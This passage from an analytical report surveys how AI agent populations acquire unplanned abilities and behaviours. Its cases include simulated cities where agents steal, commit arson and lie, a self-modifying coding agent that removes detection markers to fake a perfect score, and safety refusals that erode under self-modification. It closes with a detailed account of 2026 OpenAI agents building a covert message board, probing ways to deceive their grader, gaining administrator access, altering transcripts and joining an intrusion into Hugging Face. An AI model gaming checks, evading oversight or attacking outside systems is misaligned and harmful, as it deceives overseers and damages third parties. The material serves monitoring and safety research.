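Emergence World has an indicator that comes closer to measuring unplanned capability growth. It counts the new tools that agents add to the city's register. An agent can propose a tool at the town hall. If the proposal passes, the agent writes the code, a separate reviewing agent checks it, and an administrator agent adds the tool to the register for others to use.

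Only two tools did so across the five worlds. Agents in the Claude world used a "phase transition scanner" six times, and agents in the mixed world used an auditing tool three times. Neither tool had as many as three users, and Akkil and colleagues judge that neither materially extended what the population could do. The auditing tool has the same name as Lux v1.07, a new resident that the town hall had approved but that never appeared. Over the same period, agents in the Claude world added 32 articles to their constitution. As in TerraLingua, the agents produced far more text about what the population should do than evidence of new capabilities.

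The true number of new procedures may be higher. Agents could run Python code without registering it, and a useful method in a blog post would not count as a tool. The long approval process may also have discouraged proposals, although the prompt told agents to propose any tools they lacked.

### The same models in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in the mixed world and in a world of their own.

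| Model | Share of actions that broke rules, single-model world | Share in the mixed world | Agents in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |

They call this effect normative drift, in which an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Grok's drop is the largest change, but the comparison does not hold roles constant. The Grok world's rate covers all ten roles, whereas the mixed world had only three Grok agents. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who both took part in the first fights and thefts of the Grok world, ran on Gemini in the mixed one. Comparing only the three roles that Grok played in both worlds would be fairer.

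Agents that shared a model also behaved differently from one another. In the mixed world, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, and the third committed three.

For Claude, the evidence consists of a few actions by one agent, Kade, a risk researcher. Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade responded with one threat and two thefts, its only violations in 4,122 actions. If Kade had been equally likely to break a rule in both worlds, there would still have been about a one in four chance of no violations in the Claude world. The circumstances are more persuasive than the rates, because nobody in the Claude world burned anything down. Kade had the tool for stealing all along, so the change was in its behaviour.

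### Whether the first week revealed the outcome

Akkil and colleagues say that the worlds had visibly diverged and essentially settled into their final types within the first week. If this held generally, an operator could use a week of records to predict how a population would turn out. Their daily counts allow a partial check of this claim. The counts come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read all 70,489 actions and flagged possible violations, including lies.

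| World | Flags by 31 March (third date) | Flags by 4 April (seventh date) | Flags by 14 April (last date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 90 | 249 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 30 | 127 | 600 |
| Grok | 244 | 414 | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 23 | 23 |

The flag counts had clearly separated by the seventh date, but they had limited value for prediction. The Grok and GPT-5-mini populations had died out by about then, so their outcomes no longer needed predicting. Of the other three, the Gemini world had twice as many flags as the mixed world but kept all its agents, while the mixed world lost seven. A first-week report would have shown no flags for the Claude world, which had its first on the tenth date and ended with more confirmed deception than any other world. All 29 of its flags were for deception.

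The deception flags are unreliable. Akkil and colleagues checked all 81 flags from the five worlds against records of credits, votes and actions, and confirmed 39. Another 11 belonged to experiments in which agents had openly agreed to spread false claims, 14 were wrong, and 17 could not be checked. The classifier had sometimes treated true reports of theft or arson as lies. The records also helped distinguish proposals from completed actions. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records confirmed only two completed deals across all five worlds. The TerraLingua observer lacks this kind of audit, which was possible here because the platform recorded events independently of what agents wrote about them.

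The number of runs is a more basic problem. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving the number, and published one representative run for each. They say that the broad outcome for each world was the same in every run, which makes the early differences more credible. But one run per world cannot show how often a prediction from the first week would be wrong. If Lenski and colleagues had published only one representative population from their Avida experiment, it would probably have been one without EQU, and readers would not have learned that the ability could evolve. A proper test would fix a prediction rule using some runs and then apply it to the first week of others. Akkil and colleagues describe their results as illustrations and call early prediction a target for further work.

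Some of the published details also conflict. The Grok world's flags continue to a sixth date, although according to the text its population was gone within four days. One passage attributes 56 arsons to Flora, but the table of crimes lists 28.

### Who ran the study, and what outsiders made of it

Emergence AI owns the platform, ran the study and employed all its authors. The company's website, which hosts a blog post about the experiment called *Emergence World*, advertises "verified, governed AI agents" for businesses. The paper recommends that developers put software checks between agents and their tools, so its conclusions fit what the company sells. The released prompts and logs make it easier for others to check the results, but an independent replication would be more useful.

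Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, from September 2026, questions whether agents would behave the same way in the real world. It also reports the researchers' explanation that the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok world does not fit this explanation, since its agents began punching one another within hours. In the Claude world, which looked the most successful, agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, and Huxiu asks whether agreement without real dissent counts as democratic.

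Nobody has run the same 15-day experiment with human players, so it is hard to say whether 683 crimes in a game-like city is a lot. In November, Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) described jargon that agents had invented in an Emergence AI experiment. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the article with the same title, looked for similar work with children in simulated cities and found only studies of learning outcomes.

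### New abilities and changed behaviour

Stealing, voting and writing constitutions count only as changes in behaviour under the restored-copy test, because a fresh agent with the same model could do all three if asked.

Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) announced in July a public version of TerraLingua, to which anyone can add an agent. According to Cognizant (2026), one agent's habit of writing poetry spread through about 28 generations of its descendants, who wrote nearly 6,000 poems. Other agents read them an estimated 127,000 times. This is a clear case of a behaviour spreading through descent and artifacts. But language models can write sonnets and haiku from the start, and counts of poems and readings do not show whether the later poets were any better.

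The invented jargon is also a change in behaviour, and it could hide other changes from people who read the logs. One Anthropic agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". According to Downes, agents adopted less slang and jargon when different models took part. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication changes in populations of agents.

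The better candidates for new abilities depend on information that agents gathered during the run. TerraLingua's path markers are one, because a newborn agent could not know the way to food without them. Another is a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, which a Claude agent called Lovely published on day 12 in Emergence World's mixed city. It cited four earlier papers by residents and made four predictions with probabilities. The underlying model almost certainly had the statistical skill already, but the data and papers were new. Akkil and colleagues did not include Lovely's numbers in their own results, so the analysis is evidence that agents built on earlier work, not that they can predict what other agents will do.

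*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports a run in which success was measured by what happened in the game world. The researchers gave four agents a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents used in-game chat and a shared memory. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having reached the dragon's dimension at 13 hours and 33 minutes. The result shows that the team had the ability by the end, but the ability was not unplanned, because people had set the goal. One successful run also doesn't show how much the team owed to its stored programs and memory. Comparing a fresh team given both with a team that starts from nothing would answer that question.

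The same test would be easy to run in TerraLingua, because every newborn agent has the same model and no memories, which makes it close to a restored copy. Researchers could place newborns with identical personalities in two copies of a grid, one with the artifacts from step 1,500 and the other with none, and measure how much food each group finds. If the first group finds more, the artifacts have given the population an ability that the model alone did not provide.

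## Agents that rewrite their own memory, instructions and code

The agents in TerraLingua changed one another through notes, but the program that ran them stayed as the researchers wrote it. Other agents can rewrite their own memory, instructions and tools, the code around the model and, in some systems, the model's weights. Changes to these parts differ in how soon they take effect and how much evidence they leave.

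### What an agent can change

| Part | When a change takes effect | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | When the note next enters the model's input, often at the next session | The file, and copies in session transcripts |
| Instructions | Usually at the next session | Earlier versions, if the system keeps them |
| Tools | As soon as the agent runs the new tool | The tool's code and a log of its use |
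| Code around the model | When the modified program starts | Differences between versions, line by line |
| Weights | After training, when the new weights load | Saved weights, which people can't read as they read code |

An agent's tools can change fastest. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, a coding agent that rewrites its tools while working on a task. An operator who compares tool versions once a night could miss all but the last one.

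Memory changes are easy to make and hard to remove. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, text that an agent wrote to a memory file became part of the model's input in the next session. Deleting the file did not erase the text, because the session transcript still held a copy. When a session resumed, all three also loaded forged transcript entries as if the user had written them, provided the entries were in the right format.

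An operator therefore needs a record that the agent cannot edit. *L3M* (2026) describes a system with an append-only log. Rewinding an agent to an earlier turn restores its files but keeps the log of what happened since. Rewinding can't undo web requests already sent. The system can also start a new agent from any point in another agent's log, as the restored-copy test requires.

### OpenLife's six agents

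In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access, a budget and no assigned task, and reported on about twelve weeks of activity. The agents ran on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small local model. Each time an agent woke, the system gave its model a set of files. SOUL and IDENTITY described who the agent was, and POLICY described how it should act. The agent could rewrite all three, and background processes suggested edits based on its recent experience.

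The first agent initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote SOUL to begin with a greeting to its next self. The researchers later let the agents set their own waking intervals.

Masumori and colleagues analysed about 10,500 messages from the chat platform Discord and 70,000 turns from session transcripts. They counted a message as a reaction if someone had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. The spontaneous share grew until it dominated. But this measure depends on how busy the channel is. When a spending cap reduced the number of messages, each one was more likely to follow a quiet 15 minutes and so be counted as spontaneous, whatever had prompted it.

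The researchers also measured how easily the agents could be told apart by the content of their self-directed writing. This writing became more distinct between early April and mid-May and stayed much more distinct than at the start, but the agents remained hard to tell apart in conversation. Agents that keep rereading their own files could drift apart by chance, and a comparison group with randomly shuffled files would help show whether anything more was happening.

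The researchers changed the setup several times during the run, which prevents causal conclusions. In late April, they removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and began describing the agents as artificial life. They also merged each agent's separate sessions into one record. In May, they introduced an allowance of $15 a day, because no agent had earned enough to outlast its initial $600. They also added tools and background processes, repaired failures and created accounts for the agents. Spontaneous activity rose steeply after the April changes, but Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it emerged on its own or resulted from the new framing. Changing the instructions for three agents a few weeks before the other three would have given the researchers a comparison.

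In mid-June, sami sold a book of its essays for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. Writing and publishing essays were probably latent abilities of the model. A better candidate for a new ability is the agents' practice of recording how far they trusted each contact, which a restored copy could not know. They began doing this after an agent called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Masumori and colleagues report no test of whether these records made the agents harder to deceive.

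### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system (DGM) evolves the code around a language model whose weights stay fixed:

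1. It picks parents from an archive that starts with a single coding agent.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the resulting child on a few coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. It archives every child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent.

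An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent with a score of 50% and four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One with a score of 30% and no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the lower-scoring agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in software projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is the better estimate of improvement, because choosing the highest scorer also favours agents that were lucky or that use tricks suited to the selection tasks.

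Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all of the gain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences on that benchmark are larger than the usual variation between the full system's runs. Repeating runs on SWE-bench is expensive because one run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

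The archive records every agent's parent, code and scores. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, much as the Avida lineages that evolved EQU included harmful mutations. The archive also shows where a useful change began. One agent swapped its tool for overwriting whole files for one that could replace a single passage, and many later agents built on that change.

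This growth was planned, in that people chose the benchmark and the system scored each child and favoured the high scorers. The archive is a good test bed for detectors because researchers know when performance rose and which agents inherited each change, which they would not know for a deployed fleet. They could hide the scores, run a novelty measure or activity statistics on the archived code, and check whether the detector flagged the changes that raised performance.

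In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to address a fault in the underlying model, which sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without running the tool. They scored agents from 0 to 2, using special markers in the logs to detect fake tool use. One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, without solving the problem. Another agent scored 1.67 with real improvements. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code.

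### Successors in 2026

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. It reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), though with a different model from DGM's. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two sources of evidence for each modification. An agent can compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its own failure with another lineage's attempt at the same task. With a small Qwen model, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to about 93%. HGM reached 77.9% with the same number of tests. The evolved code solved 96.9% of the full benchmark when run with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

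In DGM, the procedure for proposing improvements is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made that procedure editable too. Across five runs, the median score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71. It stayed at 0 when the original improvement procedure was kept fixed. The starting score was 0 because the answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from correcting the format, which revealed an ability the model already had. Improvement procedures that evolved on paper review and robotics also produced better agents for grading mathematics, where the original procedure produced almost no improvement.

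*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest successor, ELITE, which is closer to a population that nobody is scoring because it uses no task results while it evolves. In each generation, it makes seven modified versions of one parent, reads their code and combines compatible changes into a single descendant. Automatic checks confirm only that the program works. Ren and colleagues measured performance afterwards, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and averaging three runs of each method. DGM and HGM had used the SWE-bench Pro tasks for selection, but none of the methods had used the other two benchmarks.

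| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE nearly matched the other methods on the tasks they had trained on and did better on the rest. An operator who tracked only the benchmark used for selection would have overestimated how much DGM and HGM had improved in general.

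In one ELITE run, the first accepted update raised the score from 60% to 81.7%. Four more updates brought it to 86.7%, with two declines along the way. Nothing in the system registered these changes. The growth was intended, since people had asked for better coding agents, but its timing and size were unknown until someone looked. A detector that could find the first jump from code and logs alone would be useful for deployed agents.

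### When self-modification makes agents less safe

The same processes can weaken an agent's safeguards. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

In an experiment on memory, a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before collecting the strategies, and 54.4% with them in its input. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%. In an experiment on workflow, 20 rounds of optimization on coding tasks reduced refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow, which produced three answers and picked one, looked harmless, but it tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

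These are changes in behaviour, because the models could already write the harmful code and the new memory or workflow made them more willing to do so. The results for tools are weaker evidence of change. Eight models each built a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task in which using it might be unsafe. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The results show that agents often build or use tools carelessly, but without an earlier measurement for comparison, they don't show that agents become more careless over time.

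Shao and colleagues also tested some agents repeatedly. Models that trained themselves for 200 steps were tested every 10 steps, and their safety declined gradually. The researchers also ran a customer-service agent with a growing memory for 100 simulated rounds, giving it 10 test queries every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

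*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found that self-training caused a similar decline in three model families. Over 500 steps, refusal rates fell by roughly 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%. The rates had stabilized by the end, so the measurements do not show a continuing fall. Longer training could still lower them further, and the paper warns that it probably would.

### What repeated tests can establish

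A release test evaluates an agent with the memory, instructions, tools, code and weights it has that day. The result remains true of that version, but after a few weeks of self-modification that version may no longer be running. The customer-service agent would have passed a release test and several later ones.

Repeated tests narrow down when a change happened. In the customer-service experiment, they showed that the change happened between rounds 50 and 60, which left ten rounds of logs to search for the cause instead of the hundred that a single test at the end would have left. An operator who has saved a snapshot at each checkpoint can also restore the versions from before and after a change and test them more thoroughly.

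A clean result is stronger evidence when the test includes more queries. If an agent behaves unsafely with probability p on each independent query, it passes n queries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that passes ten out of ten could still have an unsafe rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passes in a row. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of query in the test. For example, an office agent with a note that small payments need no check could pass every test that uses large payments and still skip the check on small ones.

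How much an agent changes between tests can also depend on how often it wakes. An agent that wakes every five minutes has 2,016 sessions in a week, while one that wakes every hour has 168. If agents set their own waking intervals, as in OpenLife, a weekly test may cover very different amounts of change from one week to the next. Testing after a fixed number of edits would be more consistent, although ELITE's first update shows that a single edit can cause a large change.

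The operator should test a restored copy of the agent with all its current files, then discard the copy. A fresh agent without the accumulated files is close to the release version, so testing it reveals little about the agent in use. If the operator tests the live agent, the test can enter its memory and affect what it does next.

Some harmful changes would pass a fixed test no matter how often the operator repeated it. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a room without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updates get the agent to its destination in the same number of steps, but one makes it knock the sushi aside. A check based only on the score and the number of steps receives identical information about both updates, so it has to give them the same verdict, whatever its threshold.

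To check a proposed update, DoppelVet looks for an alternative with the same test results but visibly different behaviour. It runs both updates from the same saved state and asks a language model whether the proposed one is riskier. Duan and colleagues measured how often a method rates a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over nine models, DoppelVet raised the score from 0.762 to 0.940 in simple grid worlds and from 0.681 to 0.826 in customer-service conversations. Over ten generations of self-modification in the grid worlds, the share of runs that became less safe at any point fell from 30.39% to 0.43%. The method works only where an operator can replay the agent's situation, and if it finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

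## How agents at OpenAI built a shared message board in 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose to let programs copy, read or rewrite shared material. In May 2026, however, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another. By mid-July, about 1,200 agents were using an unauthorised message board. They used it to look for ways to deceive the automated grader they expected to check their work, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

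Most of the evidence comes from two investigations published on August 26, 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own inquiry. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

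### The first notes

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many had no internet access. To install software, they used Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and many agents shared. On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It thought another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the package store asking for it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent judged in its recorded reasoning that this was unlikely to work.

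The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the store, so they didn't need to break into anything. As in TerraLingua, the notes outlasted the agents that wrote them. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

### Three chances to notice

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
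|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Nobody yet understood the wider implications |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made the package store unavailable, and an alert led responders to find that agents had gained administrator access | They took the store offline, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store |
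| July 7 | – | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |

By the end of June, two groups of people at OpenAI had seen the board. But OpenAI reports that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. The rebuild erased the messages only as a side effect. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these episodes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

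One reason may be how OpenAI classified the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw the later intrusion mainly as a security issue. If responders saw the July 5 incident the same way, that would explain why they found out how the agents had gained access, closed that route and restarted the work. Closing the route did not address the agents' tendency to look for one another.

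OpenAI executives may also have received an earlier warning about monitoring in general. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. According to the Times, executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible. The newspaper saw the messages, but it relies on unnamed employees for its statement that no new security measures followed.

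### From one request to 1,200 agents

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The board therefore attracted mainly agents that were stuck and had plenty of time left.

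At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for ideas in the rebuilt package store. About seven hours earlier, it had found that it could leave entries there, and it had since concluded that its task was impossible. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before this post, but PHASEONE10841's board soon became far more popular, and METR reconstructed its growth.

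| Time | Agents that had posted | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 | 1,953 |
| End of July 13 | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

The board gained 53 agents in its first three hours but only 23 in the next three. Many more joined after OpenAI launched further sets of agents on July 10 and 11. Unlike replicators in a digital soup, these agents did not create new agents, so the number that could join depended on how many OpenAI started.

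Activity peaked on July 11. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the intrusion. METR does not know why, but suspects some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI had not yet recognised what the agents were doing, so this was probably not a deliberate response.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual use of credentials connected to the package store. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already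 replaced two of them during its response. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion 69 days after the first note and 12 days after the board reappeared.

The alerts came from side effects of what the agents were doing, namely network activity, an outage and the use of credentials. No alert came from the messages themselves, although more than 70,000 messages and files had accumulated in a service that OpenAI ran.

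### How the agents divided the work

Of the messages METR could classify, excluding files, over half shared information or ideas, and more than a quarter were questions or requests. Agents specialised. Some looked for credentials or tested possible weaknesses, while others assigned tasks and tracked results. Newcomers often joined an existing line of work without considering whether it would help with their own task.

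They also developed rules for shared work, such as naming an owner for a file, asking others to hold off and allowing time for a veto. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, restored the file from its own copy. The owner thanked it on returning. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another complained that a third kept blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

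METR could sometimes tell from agents' recorded reasoning whether a convention had spread by copying or had been invented more than once. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages without adding to the crowded main list, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first, and others began to post there. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at another mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. As with replicators in random code, the convention did not spread when it first appeared. A count of mailboxes could not have shown which agents copied the idea.

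### How knowledge outlasted a single run

An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer or used up its budget. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the older agent's notes and received a file of findings and unfinished projects. It noted in its reasoning that it didn't need to repeat one of the checks because its predecessor had already done it. The new agent later sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

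The board also preserved information within a run. The agents' containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, so agents began saving copies of their notes on the board. One agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

Later groups of agents also used material that earlier groups had stored. On July 13, the first group introduced a method of signing messages to prevent impersonation. A new set of agents later rediscovered the board and adopted the method. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the package store.

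Knowledge could also persist through training. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was open, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour, so when an agent completed its task with another agent's help, training could strengthen the model's habit of looking for help. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to collaborate.

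Erasing the board on July 6 therefore removed the notes but not whatever training had added to the model's weights. Two days later, agents had built a new board by a different method. OpenAI thinks the earlier training probably made the idea come to them more easily. This is plausible but unproven, because the July agents faced much the same conditions as the May agents, with blocked tasks and a shared store, and might have reinvented the board anyway. Testing a version of the model saved before May 12 in the rebuilt environment, and comparing the results, would show how much the training mattered. Outsiders cannot do this because OpenAI has encrypted the model and restricted access to it.

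### Whether the board created new abilities

Much of what individual agents did probably relied on abilities the model already had. The first agents left notes without any example to follow, and newcomers often understood the board and began posting at once. A fresh copy of the model could almost certainly have asked for help through a shared store if someone had suggested it.

The number of agents also made rare discoveries likely. If each agent has a 0.2% chance of finding something, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it is about 91%, even if they never communicate. Communication then determines how many agents can use the discovery. After one agent reported a breakthrough early on July 11, the share of agents on the board working on the same project rose from about 20% to over 90%.

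The argument that the agents gained a new ability depends on what they achieved as a group. METR lists several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar capability probably could not have reached alone. Its best evidence comes from experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it can't learn what happens next. On the board, an agent nearly out of budget could volunteer for an experiment, and others could learn from the result. Some volunteers crashed their own runs but gave the others useful information. This way of learning requires more than one agent, just as members of the colonies in Amoeba could reproduce only together.

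METR did not have lone agents attempt the other milestones, and it acknowledges that their difficulty is hard to judge without further experiments. By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to defeat the grader, which was their main goal, and some of the coordination may have distracted them. They also spread a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade their work. OpenAI says their efforts did not improve their scores, so an operator who tracked only the benchmark results would have seen no sign of a new ability.

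Agents that read the board gained abilities by the restored-copy test, because a fresh copy of the model would have lacked the findings accumulated on the board. It is unknown how much working as a group added. Researchers could measure this by comparing a working board with one that agents can write to but not read, as in TerraLingua's inert condition.

### How reliable the reconstruction is

METR's transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the researchers estimated it by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they hid known times and predicted them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. But known times tend to be close together, so the test provided little evidence about accuracy across long gaps, and the worst prediction was off by about nine hours. The hourly pattern of growth is probably accurate,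 but the order of two inventions made close together is less certain.

The records of the main board are nearly complete for July 7 to 13. Out of 100 randomly chosen messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR assembled this evidence over three visits. The transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the activity related to the intrusion, and METR learned of the successful alterations only on the third.

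The episode in May and June is much less well documented. OpenAI limited METR's review to June 26 through July 13, and METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. The review also didn't cover how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the account of what its staff noticed and decided is mostly the company's own. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

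The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident, to analyse them. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. METR also warns that the analysing agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents on the board were, which weakens the evidence for a new group ability. METR noticed no deliberate deception but is not confident that it would have. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

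### OpenAI's defence of its production safeguards

OpenAI had run the evaluations without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most that the models could do. OpenAI argues that these safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It says that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' output on ExploitGym, and that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original level. METR did not assess the filters, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

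These results suggest that the same models would be much less likely to attack outside systems when customers use them. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards would have detected the message board. ExploitGym tasks require agents to exploit software, so a filter that flags their output would also flag agents doing what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI also ran these tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for. It estimates that the system it has since introduced to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. But in the first note, in May, an agent only asked whether anyone had a missing protein file, and a filter for dangerous cybersecurity work would have been unlikely to flag that.

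## Building a monitor for deployed agent populations

None of the alerts at OpenAI came from the agents' messages. A monitor for unplanned capability growth would examine shared material like these messages directly and test whether it lets agents do things they couldn't do before. Artificial life research and recent work on agents provide most of the components, but mainly from systems with no customers and no deadlines. The last column of the table lists what a deployed fleet would need beyond the published work. These additions are untested inferences.

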